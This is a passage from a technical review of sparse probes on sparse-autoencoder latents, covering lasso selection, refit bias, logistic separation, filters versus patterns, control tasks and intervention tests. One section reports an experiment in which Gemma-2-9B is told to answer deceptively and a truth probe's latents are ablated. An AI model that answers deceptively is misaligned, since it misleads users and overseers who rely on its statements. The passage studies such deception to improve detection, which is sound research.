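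*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ranks latents by mutual information, which measures how much whether a latent fires reveals about the class. It then fits a logistic regression with a penalty tuned by cross-validation, and repeats the selection within each training fold. This makes the tuning fairer because the held-out labels aren't used to choose the latents. The final probe still uses the same labels to select latents and estimate their weights.

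Researchers who judge a probe by its accuracy have little reason to worry about these problems. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) selects latents by mean difference and reports no change in performance across penalty types. Chanin (2026) ran SAEBench's probing test on one SAE with five random seeds in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, and the accuracy of five-latent probes had a standard deviation of only 0.003.

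Some people do interpret the weights, however. One forum post recommends fitting an elastic-net probe to SAE latents on the grounds that its weights show exactly which features matter and how much. Its example uses 64 pairs of sentences to distinguish AI and computing from other subjects. A filter reduces about 16,000 latents to 2,000, and cross-validation then chooses a pure lasso penalty, which leaves 82 latents with nonzero weights. The post reports the lasso weights without refitting them, so they are still shrunk toward zero. BoATS would have needed about 250 sentences to estimate 82 weights well, even if the author had known the right latents in advance, and the example has only 128.

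### Screening features for stability

Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Neural FOXP2*, use resampling to screen features instead of averaging their weights. They look for "language neurons", which they define as SAE latents that push a model toward writing in Hindi or Spanish instead of English. They score each latent by multiplying two numbers. For Hindi, one is how much more strongly the latent fires on a text in Hindi than on the same text in English. The other is how much a small increase in the latent shifts the model's next-word probabilities from English to Hindi. They then use bootstrap samples to check that the selected sets overlap and that the latents keep the same sign.

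This method is closer to stability selection than to BoATS. It has no probe weights to refit, and half of its score comes from changing the model's activations, which probes don't do. Like stability selection, the bootstrap check can expose latents that entered the list by chance but can't rule out near-duplicates of relevant ones.

Lists of features from a lasso can be much less stable. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) examined neurons in Google's Gemma 3 4B that a lasso-penalized probe had selected as predictors of hallucination (false statements by the model). It compared the neurons selected in five bootstrap fits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons two lists share divided by the number in either list. The average index was between 0.45 and 0.69, depending on the data set. At most a quarter of the selected neurons were also among the top-ranked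 ones under a ridge penalty. The paper attributes this to correlation, since 19 of the 22 selected neurons were strongly correlated (above 0.7 in absolute value) with a neuron the lasso had left out.

A large dictionary does not always make selection unstable. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) used the lasso to predict brain activity from more than 32,000 SAE latents. When it repeated the analysis on two halves of the stimuli, 11 of the top 15 latents were the same. Each list combines separate fits for many small brain regions, which averages out some of the chance variation that would affect a probe for a single label.

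### Why logistic refits exaggerate the weights

A logistic refit can be biased even when the researcher knows the right features and uses fresh labels. Logistic regression chooses the weights that make the observed labels most probable. When it has to estimate many weights, it partly fits chance patterns in the labels. This makes the classes look easier to tell apart than they are, so the weights come out too large.

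Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, measured this effect by generating labels from a known logistic model. With 4,000 observations of 800 independent features, the estimated weights were on average about 1.5 times as large as the true ones. With half as many features, the factor was 1.17, and it approaches 1 as the ratio of features to observations goes to 0. The estimates also varied more than the textbook formula predicts. With 800 features, the weight of an irrelevant feature had a standard deviation of 4.75, compared with a predicted 2.66.

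Even a probe with the true weights would classify only about 80% of observations correctly in these simulations. Sur and Candès show that the bias grows as the features predict the label better, so probes for properties that a network represents clearly may need more texts per feature. But the bias multiplies every weight by the same factor on average, at least for independent features, so it distorts comparisons between features in the same probe less than the lasso does.

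The problem becomes much worse if some weighted sum of the features separates the two classes perfectly. Doubling the weights in that sum always makes every observed label more probable, so no set of weights is best. Albert and Anderson showed in 1984 that finite estimates exist exactly when the classes cannot be separated in this way, as *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023) recounts.

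Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, worked out when separation becomes almost certain for independent, normally distributed features. With $p$ features and $n$ texts, both large, the boundary is

$$\frac{p}{n} = \min_t E\big[\max(Z - tV,\, 0)^2\big].$$

Here $Z$ is a standard normal variable. $V$ is the score from a probe with the true weights, scaled to variance one and multiplied by the label, so it is positive when that probe classifies a text correctly. A logistic refit almost certainly has no finite solution if there are fewer texts per feature than the boundary given by the formula. That boundary is two texts per feature if the labels are pure noise, about three if the true weights would classify 80% of texts correctly, and about seven at 92%, the accuracy of Radford and colleagues' sentiment unit.

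Kantamneni and colleagues' larger probes use 128 latents and at most 1,024 texts, or eight per latent. At 92% accuracy, this leaves little margin before the classes become separable, and choosing the 128 latents from thousands of candidates makes separation more likely. Their penalty keeps the weights finite even if the classes are separable. The forum post's probe classified all its training sentences correctly, so its 82 latents separate the classes, and an unpenalized logistic refit on those sentences would have no finite solution.

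A single latent that rarely fires can cause the same problem, no matter how many texts there are. Suppose a latent fires on only eight reviews in the sample, and each has a 90% chance of being positive. All eight will be positive in 43% of such samples, and the latent's logistic weight will then be infinite.

*The Impact of Regularization on High-dimensional Logistic Regression* (2019) notes that a penalty makes it possible to estimate the weights even when the unpenalized solution does not exist. But a penalty also shrinks the weights, and the refit was supposed to remove that shrinkage. Least squares, which BoATS uses, does not need a penalty here. With labels coded as $+1$ and $-1$, its weights stay finite even when the classes separate perfectly, as long as no feature is a weighted sum of the others.

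Omitted features also cause more trouble in a logistic refit than in least squares. In least squares, omitting a feature that is uncorrelated with the rest does not change the values that the other weights converge to with more data. In logistic regression, it can shrink them. For example, if two independent features each equal $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability and each have a logistic weight of 2, a probe with only one of them gives it a weight of 1.05, even with unlimited data, because the labels are less predictable from one feature than from both.

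### Too many latents for the labels

For an SAE with 32,768 latents, three samples per feature, the ratio at which BoATS began to work well, would mean about 98,000 labelled texts. At that ratio, the 4,000 texts in a SAEBench task would be enough for about 1,300 latents, and Kantamneni and colleagues' 1,024 texts for about 340. A researcher could shortlist that many latents and run BoATS on them, but would miss any relevant latents left off the shortlist.

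Even 98,000 texts might not be enough, because latents are zero most of the time. A latent that fires on one text in 10,000 would fire on about ten of the 98,000, and its weight would depend almost entirely on those ten labels. If a latent never fires in the sample, least squares has no unique solution until the researcher removes that latent. The figure of three samples per feature comes from simulations with independent inputs, so it may also be too low for latents that overlap.

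A larger dictionary can also split one concept among several narrower latents (feature splitting). Suppose half of the texts contain a concept, and ten latents each fire on a different tenth of those texts. Each latent's difference in class means is then a tenth as large as it would be for a single latent covering the whole concept. A filter based on mean differences could miss all ten, even though together they identify the concept perfectly. BoATS would be less likely to miss them, because the standard error of each weight would be only about 2.3 times as large as for the single latent.

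Another defect, feature absorption, occurs when one concept, A, implies another, B. According to *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues, 2025), an SAE should have one latent for A and one for B. Instead it learns a latent for A and a latent for "B except A", because then only one latent has to fire when A is present. For example, a latent for animals might not fire when the animal is an elephant, because the elephant latent fires in its place.

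Suppose the label is 1 if a text mentions an animal and 0 otherwise. Half of the texts mention an animal, and a tenth of all texts mention only an elephant. The elephant latent fires on that tenth, and the animal latent fires on the other animal texts. A probe with both latents gives each a weight of 1 and predicts the label perfectly. If selection drops the elephant latent because it fires less often, refitting lowers the weight on the animal latent to 0.83, and the probe misses every text that mentions only an elephant. Neither probe shows that the SAE splits the concept oddly. The full probe makes elephants look as important as all other animals together, although the label doesn't single out elephants.

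SAEBench looks for absorption by testing whether latents can identify the first letter of a word. The test uses sparse probing to find the main latents for a letter, then checks for other latents that point along the direction of a linear probe for that letter and fire in place of the main ones (*Feature Hedging*, 2025). *Feature Hedging* studies a related defect, in which an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features together. Training an SAE on more data doesn't necessarily reduce absorption. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that SAEs trained on at most a tenth of the usual data often had better absorption scores than those trained on all of it.

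### Latents that change between training runs

The set of available latents also depends on the SAE's random starting weights. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three SAEs on Pythia-70m, a small language model, changing only the starting weights. They counted a latent as stable if both of the other SAEs had a latent pointing in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity of at least 0.7). The share of stable latents was 64% when each SAE used 64 latents per token, 56% with 128, and 3% with 256. They also cite a 2025 study by Paulo and Belrose in which two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features.

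A feature's weight in a probe depends on the other features in the probe, so changing the SAE can change a latent's weight even if both SAEs contain that latent. Resampling the texts does not reveal this, because every resample uses the same SAE. To test for it, a researcher would have to train a second SAE, repeat the probe on its latents and match the latents of the two SAEs by direction.

Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on different amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of latents had a strict one-to-one match in the reference after training on 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Even at 5 million tokens, the accuracy of single-latent probes was close to the reference's, so probe accuracy could not be used to tell how many latents matched.

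Ghosh and colleagues also cite research suggesting that unstable latents carry little predictive signal and that different training runs represent much the same information with different sets of directions. If unstable latents do carry little signal, a probe may give large weights mostly to stable ones, and its list of latents would be more reproducible than one would expect from the overall figures. But where two runs represent the same information with different directions, neither list is more correct than the other.

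### Errors in the latents

A latent's predictive weight is well defined whatever the latent measures, but researchers usually want the latent to stand for something the network represents, and its strength only estimates that quantity. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations built from known features. The best type of SAE detected the features with an F1 score of about 0.88, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. Linear probes trained directly on the activations scored 0.974, so the activations contained information that the latents had lost.

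Suppose the true strength is $f^*$ and the latent is $f = f^* + u$, where the error $u$ is unrelated to both $f^*$ and the label. If the label's weight on $f^*$ is $\beta$, least squares on $f$ estimates

$$\beta \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f^*)}{\mathrm{Var}(f^*) + \mathrm{Var}(u)} .$$

This pull toward zero is called attenuation. It resembles shrinkage, but a penalty doesn't cause it, so refitting doesn't correct it. More labelled texts don't correct it either.

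*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of its size. An SAE normally computes all its latents in a single pass through an encoder. On artificial data with 3,072 known directions, the strengths from a standard SAE had an average correlation of 0.833 with the true ones. When Choi and colleagues kept the learned directions but optimized the strengths separately for each input, the correlation rose to 0.975. If the errors were the simple kind in the formula, the fraction would equal the squared correlation, so a true weight of 1 would appear as 0.69 with the encoder's latents and 0.95 with the optimized ones. With 12,288 directions, the SAE had learned the directions badly, and optimizing the strengths raised the correlation only from 0.157 to 0.168.

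Errors in one latent can also shift weight to another. Suppose two features have variance one and a correlation of 0.8, and the label depends only on the first, with a weight of 1. Suppose also that the first feature's latent has a correlation of 0.833 with the feature's true strength, while the second feature's latent is exact. Least squares then gives the latents weights of 0.45 and 0.44, because the second latent helps correct the errors in the first. With enough data, a selection method would keep both latents, and refitting on fresh labels would give similar weights.

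### Shrinkage inside the autoencoder

Many SAEs apply a lasso penalty to their latents during training, so the latents' strengths shrink too. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, an audit of SAE methods, Bal (July 2026) measured this shrinkage in a toy network that compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions. For 5,000 activation vectors, Bal kept the same latents active and re-optimized only their strengths to reconstruct the vectors as accurately as possible. This closed 91% of the reconstruction gap and raised the strengths by 22.5% on average.

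Bal ran the same test on a TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of latents and has no penalty. Re-optimizing closed 65% of its gap but left the average strength almost unchanged. The 22.5% increase in the first SAE is therefore good evidence of shrinkage. Much of the 91% probably comes from other errors in the encoder, because the TopK SAE also improved a great deal without having any shrinkage to correct.

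Shrinkage inside the SAE makes probe weights larger, whereas a penalty on the probe makes them smaller. If a latent's strength is too low by a constant factor, least squares compensates with a larger weight. Raising the latent's strength by 22.5% would lower its weight by 18% and leave the predictions unchanged. The ranking of the weights can still be wrong if some latents are shrunk more than others. Standardizing the latents would correct only the constant-factor part of the shrinkage.

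Choi and colleagues build the correction into training. Their method runs a lasso and then refits it, as for a probe, but the features are the dictionary's directions and an activation vector replaces the labels. They also discourage similar directions from being active together, which should reduce the harm that Lederer found refitting can cause when features are nearly collinear.

Correcting the strengths does not help when a latent fails to fire. In a TopK SAE that otherwise recovered the toy network's features well, Bal found two features whose matching latents never fired when the feature appeared alone. Each of these features pointed in almost exactly the opposite direction to another feature, and the SAE had learned one latent for each pair. Latents cannot be negative, so each latent fired for only one feature in its pair, and a probe using that latent would get no signal from the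 other.

### How the penalty changes the list of top features

Tiwari and colleagues tested how much the top features of a logistic-regression probe for true and false statements depend on its penalty. They fitted the probe without a penalty and at three penalty strengths, then compared the 30 features with the largest weights in each fit. The table shows how much each penalized probe's list overlaps with the unpenalized probe's list. A smaller $C$ means a stronger penalty. Because every list has 30 features, the Jaccard index determines how many features two lists share.

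| Penalty setting | Jaccard index | Shared features out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| $C = 1$ | 0.62 | 23 |
| $C = 0.1$ | 0.43 | 18 |
| $C = 0.01$ | 0.07 | 4 |

Training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100% throughout. Tiwari and colleagues concluded that the features such a probe relies on are not well defined until someone arbitrarily chooses a penalty, so they left this probe out of their main analysis and used a truth direction that has no penalty to set.

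They do not describe the probe as sparse, so the test shows how a penalty reorders weights, not how the lasso changes which weights are nonzero. The unpenalized list is also a doubtful standard for comparison. If the training accuracy was exactly 100% at any setting, the classes separate perfectly and the unpenalized fit has no finite solution, so the software returns the weights it has reached when it stops. But the penalized lists also differ from each other. The list for $C = 1$ has 7 features missing from the unpenalized list, and the list for $C = 0.01$ shares only 4 with the unpenalized list, so these two lists can have at most 11 of their 30 features in common.

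## Why a correct probe weight can differ from the network's readout

Suppose a researcher has unlimited labelled texts, selects every feature that helps predict the label, and refits the weights on fresh labels. The refit then gives the predictive weights exactly, with no shrinkage, selection bias or omitted-variable bias. These weights can still differ from the readout, because they depend on the labels, while the readout depends on the network's later layers.

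### The two formulas

Let $x$ be the vector of features and $y$ the label, both centred at zero. In this notation, the predictive weights are

$$\beta = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x, y),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features. The texts, their labels and the layers that compute the features determine these weights, but the later layers don't appear in the formula. If someone replaced all the later layers with random ones, the network would produce nonsense, but the probe would have the same weights.

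The readout is the average gradient of the margin,

$$r = E\!\left[\frac{\partial M}{\partial x}\right].$$

The later layers' parameters determine this gradient, so relabelling every review would change the probe's weights but not the readout. If the later layers are linear, the margin is $r^\top x$ plus a constant.

Let $k$ be a constant that converts logits into units of the label. In the linear case, regressing the margin on the features recovers the readout, $r = \Sigma^{-1}\mathrm{Cov}(x, M)$. Subtracting gives

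$$\beta - k\,r = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x,\; y - kM).$$

The weights match the rescaled readout only if $y - kM$, the part of the label that the rescaled margin misses, is uncorrelated with every feature. In other words, the network's margin must already be the best linear predictor of the label from these features, apart from its scale. If a linear probe predicts the label better than any rescaled version of the margin does, its weights cannot match the readout. (When the features are normally distributed, the formula also holds for nonlinear later layers.)

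### A feature that cancels noise

Let the label $z$ be $+1$ for half of the reviews and $-1$ for the rest, and let $u$ be noise with mean zero and variance one, independent of $z$. One neuron's activation is $a = z + u$ and another's is $b = u$. The later layers compute the margin $M = 2a$.

The variance of $a$ is 2, the variance of $b$ is 1, and their covariance is 1. The covariance with the label is 1 for $a$ and 0 for $b$. The probe's weights are therefore

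$$\beta = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The probe computes $a - b = z$ and predicts every label correctly. The network's readout is 2 for $a$ and 0 for $b$, so removing $b$ would not change the network's output. Anyone who reads the probe's weights as shares of credit would give $b$ as much credit as $a$. They might also conclude from the negative sign that $b$ counts against a positive review, although $b$ is independent of sentiment.

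A least-squares refit on both features recovers the weights 1 and $-1$ exactly from a handful of reviews, so there is no estimation error for a better method to remove. Shrinkage brings the relative weights closer to the readout. With the squared error averaged over texts, a lasso with $\lambda = 0.2$ gives $a$ a weight of 0.6 and $b$ a weight of $-0.4$. Refitting restores the weights to 1 and $-1$, so $b$'s weight grows from two thirds the size of $a$'s to the same size.

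The network in this example classifies reviews less accurately than its activations allow. If $u$ is normally distributed, the margin has the right sign for 84% of reviews, while the probe is right every time. The probe is more accurate because it performs a subtraction that the network doesn't.

The weight on $b$ also changes with the texts. Suppose that $b$ still has variance one but has a correlation of $\rho$ with the noise in $a$. The weights are then

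$$\beta_a = \frac{1}{2-\rho^2}, \qquad \beta_b = \frac{-\rho}{2-\rho^2}.$$

The weight on $b$ is $-1$ when $\rho = 1$, about $-0.29$ when $\rho = 0.5$, zero when $\rho = 0$, and $+1$ when $\rho = -1$. Researchers who sampled different kinds of text could report any of these values for the same network, even though its readout is always 2 and 0.

Neuroscientists have the same problem when they predict a mental state from brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warn about it in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, using this same pair of features with a heartbeat as the noise. In another of their examples, one channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the label and a second channel has almost none. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, and its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the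 label.

### A copy that the network never reads

If we now replace $b$ with a neuron whose activation is $c = z$, a clean copy of the label, the network still outputs $2a$. Its readout is therefore 2 for $a$ and 0 for $c$, while the best predictor gives $a$ a weight of 0 and $c$ a weight of 1. With enough data, a good selection method would drop $a$ and refitting would correctly give $c$ a weight of 1, so the probe's list would contain only the neuron that the network doesn't use.

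When two features, $a$ and $c$, each equal the label plus independent noise, a probe's weights on them are inversely proportional to the noise variances. If the variance is 1 for $a$ and 0.1 for $c$, the weights are 0.08 and 0.83. The probe gives more weight to the less noisy copy of the label, but the network's later layers may use either copy, both or neither.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) considers two identical copies of the label, $h = (y, y)$, and a probe that uses only the first. Removing the first coordinate makes that probe fail, but a new probe can read the label from the second. The effect on the network's performance depends on which coordinate the later layers read. When the copies are identical, any two weights that add up to 1 predict the label equally well. If the copies differ slightly, chance differences in a finite sample may determine which one a sparse probe selects.

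### Filters and patterns

Haufe and colleagues call the weights of a probe a *filter*. A filter extracts a signal from the features, and to do this well it must also cancel noise. A single weight may serve either purpose or both, so its size doesn't show how strongly the signal is present in that feature. They call the strength of the signal in each feature the *pattern*. For a probe with the prediction $\hat y = \beta^\top x$, the pattern is

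$$p = \frac{\Sigma\beta}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat y)} .$$

Substituting the least-squares weights gives $p = \mathrm{Cov}(x, y)/\mathrm{Var}(\hat y)$. The inverse covariance matrix cancels out, leaving each feature's covariance with the label. For a label with two classes, the pattern is therefore proportional to the difference in class means. Haufe and colleagues conclude that least squares improves the prediction, but that one could learn everything in its pattern by examining each feature separately. A researcher who wants the pattern doesn't need to select features and refit the probe, and leaving out a feature changes only the overall scale of the remaining entries.

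They tested the distinction on artificial recordings from 64 channels, which contained a signal, a stronger distractor and noise. They trained logistic classifiers to predict the label and compared the weights with the true pattern of the signal. The correlation was 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with a lasso penalty and 0.76 with a ridge penalty. Converting the weights to patterns raised the correlation to between 0.96 and 0.99. All three sets of weights were large in an area that contained the distractor but no signal, and were stable enough there across repetitions to pass a significance test.

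A probe's weights and its pattern also differ in language models. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which hidden states from the step-by-step reasoning of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B would lead the model to the right answer when inserted into a prompt that asks for a direct answer. Across 150 probes, the median cosine similarity between the pattern and the difference in class means was 0.99. The median similarity between the weights and the pattern was only 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen. The weights also varied more with the training data. Each probe had five versions trained on overlapping sets of questions. The median similarity between the two least similar versions was 0.82 for Llama's weights and 0.84 for Qwen's, compared with 0.99 for the patterns.

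A pattern is thus easier to estimate and interpret than a filter, but it shows where the label appears in the activations, which may not be what the network uses. The table compares the quantities in the two examples above and in a third, where the network does subtract $b$.

| Features | Network's margin | Probe weights | Pattern | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a = z+u$, $b = u$ | $2a$ | $a$: 1, $b$: −1 | $a$: 1, $b$: 0 | $a$: 2, $b$: 0 |
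| $a = z+u$, $c = z$ | $2a$ | $a$: 0, $c$: 1 | $a$: 1, $c$: 1 | $a$: 2, $c$: 0 |
| $a = z+u$, $b = u$ | $a - b$ | $a$: 1, $b$: −1 | $a$: 1, $b$: 0 | $a$: 1, $b$: −1 |

In the first row, the pattern matches the readout apart from its scale. In the second, it includes a neuron the network doesn't use, and in the third, it leaves out one the network does use. The first and third rows have the same features and labels, so they have the same probe weights and pattern. Only the later layers differ, so no calculation from the activations and labels alone could tell the two networks apart.

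We can also tell from the units that a pattern measures something different from a probe weight or a readout. Weights and readouts turn activations into a score, whereas a pattern is a change in the activations. If we multiplied a feature's activations by ten and adjusted the later layers to compensate, its probe weight and readout would become ten times smaller, but its entry in the pattern would become ten times larger.

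Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, have to account for this difference when they transfer directions between language models. They fit a linear map from the first model's activations to the second's, and a reverse map from the second's to the first's. They use the first map to transfer steering directions, which they add to the activations to change the model's behaviour, and the transpose of the reverse map to transfer probes.

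Patterns are natural steering directions because adding one moves the activations in the direction from negative texts to positive ones. Sadeghi and Becker found that the best steering directions were closer to the difference in class means than the best probes were. But successful steering doesn't show that the network uses every feature in the pattern. When the later layers are linear, adding $p$ changes the margin by $r^\top p$. In the second row of the table, this is $2 \times 1 + 0 \times 1 = 2$. Steering works in this case, but its whole effect comes from $a$, even though the pattern has equal entries for $a$ and $c$.

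### What control tasks test

Much of the debate about probes concerns their accuracy rather than their weights. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, ask whether an accurate probe reflects what a network represents or has learned the task itself. They test this with a control task, which assigns each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same in every sentence. A probe can predict these labels only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

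Hewitt and Liang tested probes on part-of-speech tagging with ELMo, an early language model, using both real and random labels. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The small network's high accuracy on the real labels was weaker evidence about ELMo because it could partly reflect the probe's own ability to memorize.

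Selectivity can also change the comparison between layers. A linear part-of-speech probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may be because words are easier to identify from it, rather than because it represents parts of speech better.

However, the probe $a - b$ passes such a test. It has only two weights, and if the random labels are unrelated to $a$ and $b$, it predicts them no better than chance. Its selectivity is 50 points, the maximum for two equally common labels. The test correctly shows that the activations contain the label, but the network doesn't use $b$. The probes for Llama and Qwen described above also had positive selectivity on a related control for every task, at the layers the paper focuses on, even though their weights generally pointed far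 from the pattern.

Control tasks are still a standard check, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents high selectivity as a sign that a representation really encodes a property. The network may still not use that property, and *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) treats this as a main limitation of probing. Researchers train the network on one task and freeze it, then train the probe on another task without using the original one. One can think of the probe as estimating the mutual information between the activations and the label, which would stay the same if the later layers changed.

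In an experiment Belinkov describes, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which some linguistic property had the same value in every example, so knowing the property could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' activations. Activations can therefore contain information that was not useful in training, so a network could plausibly contain copies of a label that its readout does not use.

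### The reply from sparsity

Some researchers argue that simple probes avoid this problem. Belinkov quotes a 2018 warning by Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema that a complex probe may infer features that the network doesn't use. Gurnee and colleagues make a similar case for sparse probes. Because a probe limited to a few neurons has little capacity to memorize, they consider its success "a more reliable signal" that the network represents a property explicitly and uses it downstream.

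The first half of this argument is sound. A classifier with three weights cannot memorize thousands of words, so if it succeeds, those three neurons must carry most of the information. This largely answers Hewitt and Liang's worry, but it doesn't show that later layers use those neurons.

It's reasonable to presume that training produces a neuron that closely tracks a property only if later layers benefit from it, because the neuron takes up capacity that the network could use for something else. The experiment by Ravichander and colleagues shows that this presumption has exceptions. The presumption also doesn't establish which output benefits. A neuron that tracks sentiment might help the network predict punctuation without affecting the choice between "great" and "terrible".

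A theorem by Saurez and colleagues offers more specific support. Suppose a linear operation in the network, such as the unembedding, computes a property as $w_f^\top h$, where $h$ is the activation vector. The activations of any two texts with the same value of the property can then differ only in directions perpendicular to $w_f$. The information the network uses must therefore lie along fixed directions, where a linear probe can find it.

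This gives a reason to look for used features with linear probes, but a probe may also find linear information that no later operation reads. Even when the network uses the information, the probe's weights need not equal $w_f$. In the first worked example, the network reads $a$ through a linear operation, but the probe still gives half the credit to $b$.

Nonlinear later layers can also use information that a linear probe misses. Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer on modular division, replacing the usual linear output layer with a nonlinear one. The transformer reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same hidden states reached only about 20%. Some training runs produced representations that a linear probe could decode, so the probe's failure depended on which solution the network learned.

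Making the probe sparser can help or hurt. In the first worked example, a probe limited to one feature would choose $a$, the neuron that the network reads, because $b$ alone predicts nothing. In the second, it would choose the unread copy $c$. Haufe and colleagues point out that sparse weights do not imply a sparse pattern. The second example has one nonzero weight but two nonzero pattern entries, while the first has two nonzero weights and one nonzero pattern entry. Haufe and colleagues suggest putting the lasso penalty on the pattern instead of the weights if a researcher believes that the label appears in only a few features.

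A sparse probe's weights can differ from the network's readout even when a dense probe's would match it. Suppose ten neurons each carry the label plus independent noise of variance one, and the network adds them up. Least squares on all ten gives each a weight of 0.09, exactly proportional to the readout. A probe limited to one neuron picks one of the ten, more or less at random, and gives it a weight of 0.5. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that sparse probes can miss important neurons that duplicate others, and that probing offers limited insight into causation. To find the missed neurons, they recommend removing the selected ones and probing again.

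For a sparse probe to list the features that the network uses, assuming that it estimates the predictive weights correctly, the following would have to hold:

- The network's output depends on only a few of the features that the probe can weight.
- No other feature improves the prediction of the label once the probe has those few. This excludes cleaner copies such as $c$ and features that cancel noise, such as $b$.
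- Each feature that the network uses does improve the prediction. Otherwise, the probe drops it, as it drops $a$ when $c$ is available.

Even then, only the list of features would be right. The probe's weights would match the network's only if the network combined the features in the proportions that best predict the label, which is the condition derived at the start.

Neither a probe's accuracy nor its stability across resamples shows whether these conditions hold. To check which features the output depends on, a researcher has to compute gradients through the later layers or change the features and see how the output changes. Either method measures the network's use of a feature directly, without the probe's weights.

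## Experiments that compare probe weights with interventions

In 2021, Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing to test whether a language model uses the information that a probe finds. They used a linear probe to find the directions that encode a property, removed those directions from the activations and measured how the model's performance changed, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes. According to Tiwari and colleagues, these experiments showed that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with the property's importance to the model. Antverg and Belinkov then examined rankings of individual neurons. Researchers had usually evaluated a probe's ranking with the same probe, but this test only shows how well the top neurons encode a property, not whether the model uses them. Antverg and Belinkov found that the neurons that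 best encode a property can differ from those the model uses.

More recent experiments compare a probe's weights on individual features with the effects of changing those features.

### A truth probe in Gemma

Tiwari and colleagues gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct 1,600 factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and recorded whether it answered "True" or "False". They started from an existing dense probe that separates true statements from false ones almost perfectly. They then ranked the SAE's 16,384 latents by alignment with the probe and by the average absolute gradient of the margin between "True" and "False".

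The two rankings shared 12 of their top 100 latents, compared with 0.6 expected by chance, but their rank correlation was only 0.10. Alignment with the probe is therefore a weak predictor of the gradient.

Next, they removed sets of 16 latents and counted how often the model's answer flipped.

| Latents removed | Answers flipped | Change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Activation-aware selection | 17.6% | 39.9% |
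| High in both rankings (shared) | 12.1% | 4.9% |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16.4% |
| Largest gradients | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the direction affects the output. Removing only the 16 latents most aligned with it flipped about a third as many. Compared with removing the shared latents, removing these aligned latents changed the probe's score three times as much but flipped half as many answers. Removing the aligned latents also took away more of the activation vector (13.9% of its length, against 5.7%), so the smaller effect was not due to a smaller perturbation.

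The latents with the largest gradients did no better. Neither ranking depends on how strongly a latent fires, so either list can include latents that are inactive on these statements. Removing those latents has no effect.

The most effective set took firing into account. A latent's contribution to the probe's score is its strength times its alignment, $f_i\,w^\top d_i$. Tiwari and colleagues gave each contribution a multiplier $a_i$ between 0 and 1 and minimised

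$$\frac{1}{s^2}\,E\Big[\big(w^\top h - \textstyle\sum_i a_i f_i\, w^\top d_i\big)^2\Big] + \lambda \sum_i a_i ,$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the probe's score. They removed the 16 latents with the largest multipliers, of which only 3 were among the 16 most aligned with the probe.

This procedure is close to a lasso, except that it predicts the dense probe's score instead of the label. So the method most like a sparse probe found the best set in the study. The alignment score that did badly is the projection of a dense probe onto each latent's direction, not a regression weight. The study therefore shows that this projection is a poor guide to the features a model uses, but it does not test a refitted sparse regression.

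The activation-aware method also had the advantage of starting from a direction that affects the output. It would keep $b$ if applied to the earlier probe $a - b$, even though the network ignores $b$.

When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the latents on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, removing shared latents flipped 12.2% of answers and removing an equal number of latents that ranked high only for alignment flipped 8.5%, a much smaller gap than in the table. Of 90 flips that they examined after removing 16 shared latents, 86 were from "True" to "False", and the model's accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. These latents therefore push the model toward answering "True", and removing them did not make it more honest.

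### A lasso probe in GPT-2

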